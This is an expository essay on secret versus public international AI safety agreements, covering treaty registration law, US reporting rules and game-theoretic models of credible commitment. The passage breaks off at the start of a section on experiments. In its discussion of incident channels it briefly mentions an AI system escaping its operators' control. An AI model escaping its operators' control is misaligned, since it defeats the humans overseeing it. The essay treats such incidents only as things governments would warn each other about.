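# Quiet Diplomacy and Public Commitment in International AI Safety Agreements

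## How agreements between states can be secret, informal or public

International AI safety agreements are promises between governments about how they will build, test, use or limit artificial intelligence. Governments have reason to make them because an AI system developed in one country can do harm in another, and because each government may hold back only if its rivals do. Ministers have made some of these promises at summits and published the text the same day, but officials can also make them in secret. A secret promise is easier to make because opponents at home cannot attack a concession they have not heard of, and easier to drop because few people know about it. A published promise gives more people grounds to complain when a government breaks it, though publication does not show whether the government is keeping it.

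Diplomats faced this problem long before AI, mostly over alliances, weapons and trade. Their everyday terms, such as "secret" and "informal", can mislead because they combine several things that vary separately.

### Four questions to ask of an agreement

In *Binding and Non-Binding Agreements*, a report to the Organization of American States, the legal scholar Duncan Hollis (2020) defines an agreement as commitments about future behaviour to which the participants give mutual consent. This definition covers both a treaty and a handshake between presidents. Agreements differ in who knows they exist, who knows their terms, whether they legally bind the parties, and whether anybody checks compliance.

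These four questions need separate answers, because historically not every secret deal has been loose and not every treaty has provided for inspectors.

| Agreement | Existence known to outsiders at the time? | Terms known? | Legally binding? | Compliance checked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles, 1987 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, by inspectors on site |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No inspectorate |
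| Iran nuclear deal, 2015 | Yes | Mostly | No | Yes, by international inspectors |
| Bletchley Declaration on AI safety, 2023 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| US-Dutch-Japanese deal on chipmaking exports, 2023 | Yes, from press reports | No | Apparently not | Partly: each country's export rules are public |
| US promise to remove missiles from Turkey, 1962 | No | No | No | No inspectors, but Moscow could watch for the removal |
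| German-Soviet protocol dividing eastern Europe, 1939 | No | No | Yes, in form | No |

Whether an agreement is a treaty or only a declaration is weak evidence of whether states will keep it. The Biological Weapons Convention is legally binding but has no inspectors. The Iran nuclear deal did provide for inspections, although it had no legal force.

A secret agreement is one whose existence or content the parties conceal from the public and other states. The 2023 chip deal is better called a low-profile agreement, because outsiders knew of it or suspected it but the parties did not publish its terms. In practice, the distinction is unclear. A political commitment is a promise between governments, public or secret, that is not legally binding; Hollis attributes its force to politics or morality. A side letter is a separate document that adds to, interprets or limits a main agreement, and governments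 often keep it confidential. The 1939 protocol served as a side letter to a non-aggression pact that both governments published.

A readout is a government's published account of a meeting. Each side usually issues its own, and the two may differ. Someone who reads only the readouts knows that the meeting took place but may not know what anyone promised.

### Deniability and verifiability

Deniability is a government's ability to disown a promise, or its terms, without outsiders being able to prove otherwise. It depends on what evidence exists that the government made the promise, such as a signed page or a credible witness. Verifiability is how well others can establish whether a party keeps its promise, which depends on evidence of what that party did afterwards.

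An agreement can be secret even when compliance is easy to observe. In 1962, American officials promised to remove missiles from Turkey but would not put the promise in writing, so Washington could deny having made it. Moscow could still tell whether Washington had kept its word, because missiles leaving a base are hard to hide. The Bletchley Declaration is public, so no signatory can deny having signed it, but an outsider would struggle to establish whether any of them has acted differently since.

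Both properties also depend on whose knowledge is at issue. A government may be able to deny a promise to newspapers and voters while its partner holds a full record of the conversation. Secrecy also reduces the number of people who can verify that a promise was kept. Observers could see the missiles leave Turkey in 1963 without knowing that their removal fulfilled a promise. If the missiles had stayed, only the few people who knew the terms could have called it a breach. Publishing the terms lets more people judge compliance, but it cannot make hidden conduct visible. The table has a separate column for actual checking because no one may check a promise even when it is easy to verify.

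### From Wilson's open covenants to Article 102

The modern rule against secret treaties grew out of the First World War. In the Treaty of London of 1915, Britain, France and Russia secretly promised Italy territory in return for joining their side. The Bolsheviks published that treaty and others after taking power in November 1917, embarrassing the governments that had signed them. Two months later President Woodrow Wilson put "open covenants of peace, openly arrived at" first among the Fourteen Points, the American programme for a peace settlement.

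Wilson's phrase covers both the agreement and the negotiations, but states have since treated the two very differently. Governments routinely negotiate in secret and then publish what they agreed, as they did with the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement whose closed talks drew many complaints. A rule dating back to 1927 also protects private negotiation by barring international courts from holding a state to concessions it offered in direct talks that failed. When the final text is published, outsiders can read what states promised and hold them to it, which they can't do if the agreement itself is secret.

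Wilson also shaped the first legal sanction against secret agreements. Article 18 of the Covenant of the League of Nations required members to register every treaty with the League and said that no treaty "shall be binding until so registered". Wilson personally contributed the second provision, according to the legal historian Megan Donaldson in *The Survival of the Secret Treaty* (2017). Governments soon got around this rule. In September 1920 France and Belgium concluded a military accord, exchanged letters approving it, and registered the letters but kept the accord's terms secret. A French series of published documents included the accord in 1999.

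The following year, a League committee of jurists, including legal advisers to the French, Belgian and British foreign ministries, proposed a milder sanction than Wilson's. States would only lose the right to invoke an unregistered treaty before the League's bodies and its court. The *Manchester Guardian* reported the proposal under the headline "A Threat to the League".

The United Nations Charter of 1945 contains a sanction very close to the milder one. Article 102 requires members to register every treaty and international agreement with the UN Secretariat "as soon as possible", and requires the Secretariat to publish it. No party to an unregistered treaty "may invoke that treaty or agreement before any organ of the United Nations". A state that hides a treaty therefore breaks its duty to register and cannot enforce the treaty through the UN's organs, including its principal court. The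 Charter omits the Covenant's words about binding force, so failing to register a treaty does not make it void.

The International Court of Justice confirmed this reading in 1994, in a dispute between Qatar and Bahrain over islands and a sea boundary. The foreign ministers of Qatar, Bahrain and Saudi Arabia had signed minutes of a meeting in Doha in December 1990, but Qatar applied to register them only six months later. Bahrain argued that the delay showed nobody had thought of the minutes as a treaty. The Court held that an agreement registered late, or never, "remains no less binding upon the parties". Bahrain's foreign minister also said he had meant to sign only a statement recording a political understanding. The Court saw no need to consider what he had intended, because the text listed commitments that both governments had accepted.

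States can also enforce a secret treaty without the UN. If one state breaks the treaty, its partner may suspend some of its own obligations in response, or sue before a tribunal that is not a UN organ, though a lawsuit may well expose the treaty.

Political commitments need not be registered, because lawyers read Article 102 of the UN Charter as covering only binding agreements. The International Law Commission, the UN body that drafts and clarifies legal rules, is now trying to define these commitments. In *Non-legally binding international agreements*, Rolf Einar Fife (2026), the chair of its drafting committee, presented a provisional definition, which covers written agreements between states or international organisations that "as such" create no rights, obligations or other binding effects under international law. A government that wants confidentiality without breaching the Charter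 can therefore make its promise nonbinding. But, as with the Doha minutes, officials who write "the parties agreed" in the record of an AI dialogue may create a treaty without realising it.

### What the US government must tell Congress

Domestic law can force disclosure where Article 102 does not. Any serious AI arrangement would probably involve the United States, which has unusually detailed rules. These date from the Case-Zablocki Act of 1972, which Congress passed after one of its subcommittees discovered that the executive branch had concluded military base and assistance agreements without Congress's knowledge. The Act required the Secretary of State to send Congress every binding international agreement that had not gone to the Senate as a treaty. According to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part III)*, agreements whose publication would harm national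 security still had to be sent, but only to the two foreign affairs committees and under an injunction of secrecy.

For fifty years, US law did not require nonbinding deals to be reported to Congress. According to the legal affairs site Just Security, a single agency could conclude one without the State Department hearing of it. Congress changed the law in 2022, with effect from September 2023. The State Department must now report some of these deals, called "qualifying non-binding instruments", every month alongside binding agreements, and must publish most texts within about 120 days of their taking effect. An instrument qualifies if it could reasonably have a significant impact on US foreign policy, or if the chair or the senior minority member of either foreign affairs committee asks about it in writing.

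The U.S. Code's *United States international agreements and non-binding instruments; transparency provisions* guards against the tactic that France and Belgium used in 1920. It defines the "text" that Congress must receive to include any side letter made in conjunction with the agreement, whatever its title. Classified agreements go to Congress in a classified annex and are not posted on the public website.

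The larger exemption is in the Act's definitions, which exclude any nonbinding instrument that rests on the authorities of the Defense Department, the armed forces or an intelligence agency. This leaves a major gap in reporting on AI. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) names a multilateral political understanding on responsible military use of AI among the instruments that the State Department has reported. If the Pentagon had made the same promises under its own authority, the Act would not have required anyone to tell Congress. Spoken political commitments may also be exempt, since the Act expressly requires officials to write down oral agreements only when they are binding.

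Compliance with the rules has been patchy. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, covers the first eighteen months of the new system in *International Commitments* (2026). The State Department reported 311 agreements and instruments in that time, 90 of them late. One agreement concluded in November 2024 reached Congress about five months later. The department also missed the 120-day publication deadline about half the time. Hollis (2026) points out in *GAO Goes After State (Again) for Treaty Practice* that 88 of the 311 were nonbinding. That count excludes any that the defence and intelligence agencies arranged for themselves. The publisher of *Lawfare*, a national security law site, has sued the State Department over late and missing texts, and in August 2026 a federal court allowed most of the case to proceed.

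### The defence of secret agreements and the democratic objection

In *A (Qualified) Defense of Secret Agreements* (2017), Ashley Deeks argues that the bad reputation of secret deals is outdated. Deeks, a law professor who later served as a legal adviser at the National Security Council, estimates that the United States concludes about a dozen legally binding secret agreements a year and probably many more political ones. Some are secret to protect information that would lose its value if disclosed, such as a method of collecting intelligence. Others are secret to spare a partner government embarrassment, because its public would see the deal as a surrender of sovereignty.

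The reason for secrecy most relevant to AI is that keeping discussions from the public can make governments more open with each other. Deeks gives the example of Russia and the United States, which might discuss the nature and number of their nuclear weapons only in private. Two governments exchanging information about what their most advanced AI systems can do would be in a similar position.

Deeks is less comfortable with two further motives for secrecy: avoiding a public that would object, and hiding a deal of doubtful legality. The defence of secret commitments draws on a survey of American ones that have come to light. Most were consistent with the UN Charter, and some advanced its aims, for instance by lowering the chance of war. This is useful evidence that governments don't hide only what is shameful. But Deeks concedes that the commitments that surfaced may not resemble those that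 stayed hidden. Governments have most reason to guard the deals that would look worst, so the survey may make secret commitments look better than they are.

Democratic critics object that citizens cannot approve, reject or vote against a promise they do not know about, even if it is consistent with the Charter. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee took a broadly similar view when Congress extended the reporting law. In its report in the Congressional Record (2022), the committee called accountability to Congress and transparency for the public "essential to our democracy", but asked for public transparency only "to the greatest extent appropriate". The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, goes further and objects that "transparency is not the same as consent". This is hard to dispute under the American law, because publication comes after an agreement has taken effect.

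Confidential reporting to a legislature partly answers the objection. It lets someone outside the executive protest, and it leaves a record that a later government cannot easily deny having. But legislators who read a classified annex cannot tell voters what is in it. Confidential reporting works best for Deeks's first kind of case, where the details are sensitive but the public already knows and broadly accepts the policy. It does little to answer the objection when a government hides a deal because voters would hate it.

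### What an AI agreement might promise

How much secrecy matters for an AI promise depends partly on what outsiders could see anyway. This varies considerably among the four kinds of promise that recur in discussions of AI safety between states.

Governments might set up an incident channel and promise to use it to warn each other of serious AI incidents, such as a system escaping its operators' control or an automated cyberattack that nobody ordered. Outsiders could easily confirm that the channel exists but hardly ever that a government uses it as promised, because a government that is hiding an incident sends no warning, just like one that has had no incident. They would discover a breach only if they learned of the incident some other way.

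Testing before release is easier to observe, at least in part. The release of a major AI model is usually public, and a developer or a government institute can publish test results alongside it. An outsider can then see that a report exists, but has to trust that the tests were demanding and the results complete. A model that a company or an army uses only internally may have no release date to check against.

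Human control of weapons is probably the hardest of the four for outsiders to observe. A government might promise that only a person will decide to launch a nuclear weapon or fire on a human target, but the missile or drone can look identical whether or not the government keeps this promise. The difference is in software and command procedures, which armed forces guard closely because a rival who understood them could look for ways to defeat them.

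Limits on training would restrict how large or capable a new AI model may be, usually by capping the computing power used to make it. Training the most advanced models takes very large numbers of specialised chips in data centres that draw as much electricity as a city, and satellites can photograph the buildings and their cooling equipment. But a data centre training a forbidden model looks much like one answering customers' questions, so an outsider could see that a country has the means to break its promise but not whether it has done so.

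## What formal models say about public and private promises

A government's promise to hold back on AI is hard to believe if the government would gain by breaking it. Game theorists have studied this kind of problem since the 1950s, mostly with threats of war in mind. A commitment is credible when others have reason to believe it because the state would lose more than it gained by breaking it. Reiter (2025), in *Introduction: Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, traces the usual solution to the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued that a state can make its commitments more credible by tying its own hands, so that it either cannot go back on them or would suffer badly if it did.

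The models built on this idea share a structure and differ mostly in who is watching the players. Each model specifies the players (usually two governments), the moves open to them, and the payoff each receives from every possible outcome. The theorist then looks for an equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no player would gain by changing only its own strategy.

### Fearon's model of a public crisis

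Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, modelled a crisis as a war of attrition, in which each side waits for the other to give up. Two states dispute a prize, and at every moment each leader can escalate, back down or attack. If either attacks, both end up worse off than if the dispute had never happened. If one backs down, the other takes the prize, and the leader who backed down incurs an audience cost, which is the political damage a leader suffers at home for publicly promising or threatening something and then backing down. In the model, this cost rises as the crisis goes on.

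The effect is easiest to see when each leader knows the other's costs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that war would cost each leader 30, and that each day of public escalation adds 3 to the first leader's audience cost and 1 to the second's. After day 10, the first leader would rather fight than retreat, but the second would still rather retreat, because retreat would cost 10 and war 30. Both can work this out in advance, so the second leader gives up at the start, before incurring any audience cost, and the first leader wins because the public at home would punish a retreat more harshly.

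In the full model, each leader knows how damaging war would be for their own side but not for the other. Leaders who dread war tend to back down early, so a leader who keeps escalating in public looks increasingly willing to fight. Fearon found that the side with the stronger domestic audience is less likely to back down, and suggested that democracies can therefore signal their intentions more credibly than autocracies. A private threat carries no audience cost in the model, so a bluffing leader can make one as easily as a serious leader can, and the other side learns nothing from it.

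Fearon's conclusion that a leader always gains from higher audience costs depends on how the model handles doubt. *Audience Costs and Reputation in Crisis Bargaining* (Özyurt 2014) keeps the same game but lets each leader suspect from the start that the other might be stubborn and never back down. Leaders who aren't stubborn can then pretend to be. In equilibrium, the leader who is less sensitive to audience costs is more likely to give up at any given moment, so holding out earns that leader a reputation for stubbornness sooner. This reputation outweighs the advantage of a harsh public when the odds that a leader is stubborn exceed the value of the prize divided by the cost of war. If the prize is worth 10 and war costs 40, the threshold is odds of one to four, or one stubborn leader in five. Going public is therefore a poor tactic in some disputes, particularly when the prize is small and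 war would be ruinous.

### Tying hands and sinking costs

Leaders can also gain credibility by spending money in advance, for example by mobilising troops. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, called this kind of costly signal sinking costs, because the leader does not get the money back whatever happens. He distinguished it from tying hands, in which a leader creates audience costs that arise later and only if the leader fails to follow through. In the equilibria of both games, leaders never bluff, meaning that they do not send the signal and then fail to act when challenged. Fearon also found that leaders do better on average by tying hands, even though this makes war more likely, because a leader whose threat succeeds never incurs the audience costs.

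Real actions tend to mix the two. In *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, Slantchev (2005) pointed out that mobilising troops costs money and also raises the chance of winning, which makes fighting more attractive afterwards. When one act does both, bluffing can occur in equilibrium after all. An AI counterpart might be building an inspection centre at a government's own data centres. The money is spent whether or not the government complies, but if foreign inspectors then work there, cheating also becomes harder.

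### Why private threats can work

Governments have always used a great deal of private diplomacy, though they would have little use for it if only public threats worked. *Efficient Secrecy* (Kurizaki 2007) explains this with a model in which the receiver of a threat has a domestic audience, as the sender does. The sender chooses between a public threat, a private threat and no threat. The receiver gives in or resists, and if it resists, the sender fights or backs down. If the threat was public, the receiver suffers politically at home for giving in to a foreign demand, and the sender for backing down. Neither faces this penalty after a private threat.

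Suppose, for illustration, that the receiver would lose 10 by giving in, another 15 if it were publicly humiliated, and 40 in a war. Under a private threat, it should give in whenever it puts the chance of war above 25 percent, since a quarter of 40 is 10. Under a public threat, it would lose 25 by giving in, so it should do so only above 62.5 percent. A private threat that the receiver thinks has a 30 percent chance of leading to war is then as effective as a public one it believes completely.

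Kurizaki's main result is that making a threat privately makes it less believable but easier to yield to, and the second effect can make up for the first. The historical case is the Alaska-Canada border dispute. President Theodore Roosevelt privately told London that the United States might use force, and a tribunal settled the matter largely in Washington's favour in 1903.

Private statements can also carry information in other ways. Trager (2010) argues in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* that even a private threat always carries some risk, because it may convince the other state that the sender is hostile and damage relations well beyond the issue at hand. A government that cares little about the issue has reason to keep quiet, so the governments that do threaten are more likely to mean it.

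A related paper by the same political scientist, *Multi-Dimensional Diplomacy* (2010), models two governments that disagree over two issues. In its numerical example, each issue has a 60 percent chance of mattering enough to the threatening government that it would go to war over it. That government can say privately which issues matter, without any direct penalty for lying. In equilibrium it tells the truth when only one matters, because admitting that the other is unimportant gets it the one it wants. It claims that both matter when both do and also when neither does, so this claim is sometimes a bluff. The receiver still raises its estimate of the chance that only a double concession will prevent war, from 36 to 69 percent. After hearing the claim, it concedes both issues with a probability of 64 percent, compared with 16 percent if the two sides could not communicate.

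Trager finds that when only one issue is under negotiation, talk achieves nothing if bluffing carries no direct penalty. This gives some support to discussing AI limits alongside export controls or nuclear risks, because a government can then show which issues it cares about by admitting that others don't matter to it.

### Public demands and closed doors

Privacy helps negotiators when they are deciding what to ask for, as well as when they have to yield. In Leventoğlu and Tarar's *Prenegotiation Public Commitment in Domestic and International Bargaining* (2005), each of two negotiators can publicly promise constituents a certain outcome, and suffers politically for accepting less. A promise gives a negotiator leverage because the other side knows that accepting a small share would now do that negotiator political harm.

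Public demands can leave both governments worse off when both make them. Suppose two governments are dividing 10 units of advantage, again with invented numbers. If neither announces a demand, each gets 5. If only one publicly demands 7, the other gives way and gets 3. If both demand 7, they eventually settle at 5 each, but each loses 1 at home for breaking its word, leaving 4. Announcing is better whatever the other government does, because it yields 7 instead of 5 if the other stays silent and 4 instead of 3 if the other announces. Both therefore announce and get 4, when each would have had 5 if neither had announced.

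Leventoğlu and Tarar found that a prisoner's dilemma arises when the two negotiators face fairly similar costs for violating their public commitments, and saw secret negotiation as a way out. In *Public commitment in crisis bargaining* (2009), Tarar and Leventoğlu later showed that war can result when both sides make such commitments, even if each knows everything about the other. They also suggested that a leader who declares something indivisible may just be bargaining, and that compromise remains possible. Ministers who call their country's AI programme "non-negotiable" may be doing the same.

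A second group of models concerns the negotiators' own careers. Fingleton and Raith, in *Open Covenants, Privately Arrived At*, compared bargaining that the public can watch throughout with bargaining where it sees only the final outcome. The public does not know how skilled its negotiator is at reading the other side. When it can watch the talks, less skilled negotiators bargain more aggressively to hide their weakness. David Stasavage (2004), in *Open-Door or Closed-Door?*, modeled constituents who suspect that their representative may not share their preferences. A representative whom they can watch has reason to take an uncompromising position to show loyalty, even when a compromise would serve the constituents better. Talks then break down more often. Private talks remove this incentive to posture but make a disloyal representative harder to identify.

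Opacity also helps with diplomatic gestures. Malis and Smith (2021) modelled visits by one leader to another, which voters in the host country may take as a sign of foreign support. The host can offer concessions in exchange for a visit, but if voters suspect that every visit was obtained this way, they learn little from one. Malis and Smith conclude that such exchanges benefit both leaders only if the negotiations are somewhat opaque. A joint appearance at an AI summit might likewise benefit both leaders but be poor evidence that they agree, because the public cannot see what was exchanged for it.

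All of this supports private talks, but almost none of it supports keeping the resulting agreement secret.

### Secret promises to an enemy

In most of the models so far, each government tries to get something from its opponent. AI safety agreements depend more on reassurance, which means convincing a rival that one will hold back even when nobody forces one to. Such promises seem even less credible than threats, since a government that plans to cheat would gladly make them too.

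In *Tying Hands Behind Closed Doors*, Yarhi-Milo (2013) offers a theory of why an enemy might believe a private promise. In her account, a leader who wants better relations with an enemy but faces strong opposition at home gives the enemy a secret assurance. The enemy then holds information that could ruin the leader if it came out, and the leader cannot control whether it does. Yarhi-Milo calls this "autonomous risk". A leader who did not intend to cooperate would have little reason to take this risk, so the enemy can treat the assurance as a sign of good faith even though it is only words.

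Yarhi-Milo tests the theory on Richard Nixon's secret assurances to the Chinese leadership in 1972 and on the secret talks between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization that led to the Oslo I Accord of 1993. Both cases fit the theory's opening conditions well. Nixon had conservative supporters who were devoted to Taiwan, and merely talking to the PLO was politically dangerous for Israeli officials.

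The theory implies that the deniability some diplomats value makes a private promise less credible. The enemy's leverage over the leader depends on being believed if it reveals the promise. If nobody wrote anything down and the leader can easily deny the story, the leader has little to fear from exposure, so the enemy has little reason to trust the assurance. Written proof therefore makes the assurance more valuable to the enemy.

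The threat to leak a secret promise has other limits as a way of enforcing it. It works only on a leader whose domestic opponents are strong enough to matter and would object to the promise. It applies to the leader personally, so it may disappear when the leader leaves office. The partner can also use it to demand further concessions from a leader who is keeping the promise. Finally, the partner must detect a breach before punishing it, and secrecy does not help with detection.

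Governments can signal secretly through actions as well as words. Carson and Yarhi-Milo (2017), in *Covert Communication*, cite Nixon's secret bombing of Cambodia as an episode suggesting that leaders use covert action to convey intentions to adversaries. The bombing was hidden from American voters but not from the people being bombed.

### When cheating in secret is expensive

A rival that has made no hostile move may be cooperative or may be hiding what it is doing. Yoder and Spaniel (2022), in *Costly Concealment*, argue that an absence of visible hostility is still informative, because hiding a hostile policy makes it less effective. A government can lower the risk of exposure by restricting communication among its officials and monitoring its staff, but officials need to communicate to plan and carry out the policy.

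The model has a sender and a receiver. The sender either cooperates or defects, and only the sender knows how much it would lose by defecting. If it defects, it also chooses a level of secrecy, *s*, between 0 and 1. An open defection that the receiver tolerates is worth 1 to the sender, before subtracting that loss. Secrecy reduces this value to 1 − *αs*, where *α* measures how much damage secrecy does. The defection stays hidden with probability *s*(1 − *t*), where *t* is the transparency of the sender's policymaking. The receiver then either accommodates the sender or contains it. Containment lowers the receiver's own payoff and eliminates the sender's gains from defecting.

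If the receiver contains any defection it sees and otherwise accommodates, a defecting sender chooses *s* to maximize (1 − *αs*) × *s*(1 − *t*). Yoder and Spaniel show in their *Supplementary Appendix* (2022) that the best choice is *s* = 1/(2*α*), which makes 1 − *αs* equal to one half. A government that hides its defection optimally therefore gives up half of the defection's value and still faces some chance of exposure. Its expected gain is (1 − *t*)/(4*α*).

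To illustrate the formulas, suppose that total secrecy would destroy 80 percent of the policy's value, that continued cooperation costs the sender 0.1, and that senders' private costs of defecting are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If policymaking is completely opaque (*t* = 0), about 41 percent of senders defect, and a receiver that sees nothing suspicious should still put the chance of a hidden defection at about 30 percent. Raising transparency to 0.6 deters some cheating, so only about 23 percent defect. It also makes a clean record more convincing, because the chance that an innocent-looking sender is cheating falls to about 7 percent.

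The burden that containment places on the receiver matters just as much. If the burden is too great, the receiver tolerates everything, and senders who want to defect do so openly. If it is very small, the receiver contains the sender regardless of what it sees, and good behaviour earns no trust. Between these extremes, a little more transparency can help even a sender that plans to cheat, because it makes the receiver willing to accommodate senders that look cooperative. Still more transparency leaves that sender worse off again.

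Yoder and Spaniel's historical example is Germany's attempt to reassure other powers in July 1914. Reassurance can be informative on average and still be false in a particular case, as it was here, because Germany had already promised to back Austria-Hungary against Serbia.

Applied to AI, the argument depends on how much concealment would hinder a project (*α*). A secret training project might have to do without outside suppliers, open recruitment and the advice of colleagues who lack clearance, which would slow it down. But if a small team could do the work inside a data centre that already runs for other purposes, concealment would hinder it little, and a clean record would be weak evidence of compliance. The burden of concealment probably also differs a good deal between countries, because a government that already keeps its AI laboratories closed would give up less by hiding a project.

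Rivals may also suspect an undeclared programme if a country's models improve faster than its declared computing power would allow. Joseph and Malis (2026) model how a government counters this sort of inference with a cover story, an overt action that offers another explanation of how it got what it wanted. A well-publicised research programme on more efficient training would be a good cover story in this case. Cover stories can also protect secret cooperation. Washington could explain the withdrawal of its missiles from Turkey by saying, truthfully, that they were obsolete.

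### What changes when the promise is one of restraint

Fearon's account of audience costs applies only partly to AI safety agreements. In his crisis game, everyone sees a leader back down, but a government that has promised not to train a certain kind of model can break that promise in secret, and its audience may never find out. Breaking a public promise still carries a penalty, but the expected penalty is the full penalty multiplied by the chance that someone discovers the violation.

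Voters may also have less interest in punishing a broken promise than a failed threat. Backing down from a threat humiliates the country and gains it nothing, but secretly breaking a promise of restraint may benefit the country, and some voters will approve. Ashworth and Ramsay (2019), in *Optimal Domestic Constraints in International Crises*, asked how citizens who care about their own welfare should treat their leaders. They should always punish a leader who starts a crisis and then backs down, but whether they should punish that leader more than one who goes to war depends on the status quo and the costs of war. If punishment depends on voters' interests even in a crisis, it is even less certain when a leader breaks a promise to a rival. Domestic audience costs for breaking an AI agreement are probably highest where citizens fear the technology and lowest where they see the agreement as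 a favour to a competitor.

Sinking costs is a much less useful signal for promises of restraint than for threats of war. Mobilising troops is informative because a government that is serious about fighting will accept a greater loss to mobilise than one that is not. With promises of restraint, this can reverse, because an honest government gains only from the other side's restraint, whereas a cheat also gains from cheating. The cheat might then accept an even greater loss to get into the agreement, so a large sacrifice cannot distinguish the two unless the honest government values mutual restraint much more highly. Measures that harm a government only if it cheats, such as inspections backed by penalties, do not have this weakness.

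Trager's argument about the dangers of threatening also doesn't apply to promises of restraint. A private threat is believable because it may sour relations, a risk insincere governments avoid. But a private promise of restraint improves relations, so insincere governments want to make one too.

Kurizaki's point about humiliation applies best to AI agreements. A government might privately accept a limit on its AI programme that it could never accept after a public ultimatum. But privacy does nothing to help ensure that the government keeps to the limit afterwards. A leader yields over a boundary once, whereas a limit on training has to hold for years, through changes of government, and the gain from cheating may grow as the technology improves.

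### An illustration: when a promise holds

A simple inequality brings these arguments together. Let *g* be what a government gains by cheating, *p* the chance that others detect the breach, and *c* what the government loses if they do. Cheating is worth *g* − *p* × *c* on average, so a promise holds when

*p* × *c* > *g*.

The numbers in this example are invented, and only their relative sizes matter. Suppose a state gains *g* = 10 by breaching an agreement. If the agreement is secret, a state caught breaching it loses 20 because its partner retaliates. If the agreement is public, the loss doubles to 40 because voters, allies and other signatories also respond. Without inspectors, a breach of a public promise might have a 0.2 chance of detection. The expected loss is then 0.2 × 40 = 8, which is less than *g*, so the promise fails. With inspectors, a breach of a secret promise might have a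 0.6 chance of detection. The expected loss is then 0.6 × 20 = 12, which is more than *g*, so the promise holds.

| Promise | *p* | *c* | *p* × *c* | Holds if *g* = 10? | Holds if *g* = 20? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret, no inspection | 0.2 | 20 | 4 | No | No |
| Public, no inspection | 0.2 | 40 | 8 | No | No |
| Secret, with inspection | 0.6 | 20 | 12 | Yes | No |
| Public, with inspection | 0.6 | 40 | 24 | Yes | Yes |
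| Secret, breach easy to see | 0.8 | 20 | 16 | Yes | No |
| Public, breach easy to see | 0.8 | 40 | 32 | Yes | Yes |

A public promise deters breaches better than a secret one whenever the chance of detection is the same, because publicity raises *c*. The difference matters most when breaches are easy to see and the temptation is large. With *p* at 0.8 and *g* at 20, the public promise holds and the secret one does not. A public promise can also hold without inspectors if publicity raises *p*, since employees and journalists who know what a government has promised know what to look for. If they raise the chance of detection from 0.2 to 0.3, the expected penalty for breaking the uninspected public promise reaches 12, and the promise holds. If *p* stayed at 0.2, the political penalty would have to exceed 50 for the promise to hold.

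A secret arrangement deters cheating better than a public one only if it allows enough extra inspection to make up for the smaller penalty. With these costs, the chance of detection must be more than twice as high under the secret arrangement. That could happen if a government would admit inspectors only if nobody else knew, perhaps because monitoring close enough to catch cheating may also expose military secrets. If the same inspectors could be admitted openly, secrecy would not strengthen the deterrent.

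False alarms make every row weaker. If inspectors wrongly accuse an honest government with probability *f*, that government expects to lose *f* × *c* even when it complies, so the condition becomes (*p* − *f*) × *c* > *g*. A false alarm rate of 0.1 lowers the left side for the secret inspected promise from 12 to 10, which no longer exceeds the gain from cheating.

In an agreement with many members, publicity can also change *g*. Carnegie and Carson (2018), in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, question the common view that exposing violations strengthens the rules. Governments that learn of one violation may conclude that others are cheating too, and holding back is worth less to them when others do not.

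Nobody can measure *p*, *c* or *g* for a real AI agreement, and the governments involved would probably disagree about all of them. A formal model can show that a secret promise could hold under stated conditions, but it cannot by itself show how often those conditions occur. Most of these models also treat a government as a single player that knows everything it is doing. In practice, a foreign ministry can promise restraint in good faith while a defence laboratory, never told of the promise, carries on as before, and secrecy makes this more likely.

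## What experiments and declassified documents show

The models described so far assume that citizens punish leaders who break their word and that foreign governments expect this punishment. Researchers have tested both assumptions, mostly by surveying the public about hypothetical crises and occasionally by reading what officials wrote during real ones. The surveys support the theory of audience costs much more strongly than the archives do. Almost all of this evidence concerns threats of force, so it is only indirect evidence about promises of restraint.

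### Do citizens punish a leader who backs down?

Audience costs are hard to measure in past crises, because leaders who expect punishment try to avoid it. Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, therefore presented more than a thousand American adults with an invented crisis in which a country had sent its army to take over a neighbour. Some respondents, chosen at random, read that the president stayed out, while others read that the president threatened to push out the invaders and then did nothing. The invader won in both versions and no American fought, so any difference in opinion came from the empty threat. About 49 percent disapproved of the president who made the empty threat, compared with 33 percent for the one who stayed out, an audience cost of 16 percentage points. The audience cost was higher when the president had escalated further before backing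 down.

Later researchers have mostly accepted that the effect exists and argued about what causes it. A president who makes a threat and then backs down has been inconsistent, but may also look belligerent for having made the threat or incompetent for having made it badly. Nomikos and Sambanis argue in *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (Duck of Minerva, 2019) that respondents don't know why the leader backed down, so they guess, and often conclude that the leader is incompetent. In their experiment, perceived incompetence accounted for a 28 percent drop in approval, far more than inconsistency did. The size of the audience cost also changed when they gave respondents more information about the crisis.

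If they are right, the penalty for breaking an AI agreement could be quite small. A government that gains a lead by deliberately training a forbidden model has been dishonest, but it would look incompetent mainly if it got caught.

Tomz also measured only the approval a president loses by backing down. Trager and Vavreck (2011) point out in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* that the 16-point loss reveals little about whether a threat is credible unless we also know how much approval the president would lose by going to war. If bluffing loses the president 16 points and an unpopular war loses 20, the president would still rather back down, and a rival who knows this can ignore the threat. Trager and Vavreck ran two large experiments that measured approval after every outcome, including war. The equivalent for AI would be to ask voters what they think of a leader who keeps a promise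 to limit training while a competitor pulls ahead. A leader who expects to lose more support by keeping the promise than by breaking it has no domestic reason to keep it.

Leaders can also avoid some of the penalty for backing down by justifying the decision. In *Is There a Trump Effect?* (2019), Evers, Fisher and Schaaf found that both Barack Obama and Donald Trump could reduce audience costs by saying that backing down was in America's interest. Even Democrats, who doubted Trump's credibility, accepted this justification from him. A government that abandons a limit on AI could easily adapt it, since it can always say that the other side was about to cheat.

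Sometimes the public would rather the leader did not follow through. *Trade Rage* (2021), a study of threats to raise tariffs, found that Americans disapproved of the president for making the threat but generally supported backing down, apparently because they cared more about avoiding higher prices than about consistency.

### How a rival's threats look from outside

An audience cost makes a threat credible only if the other side knows about it. Two experiments have studied this from the perspective of the side receiving the threat, and they also allow a comparison between public and private statements.

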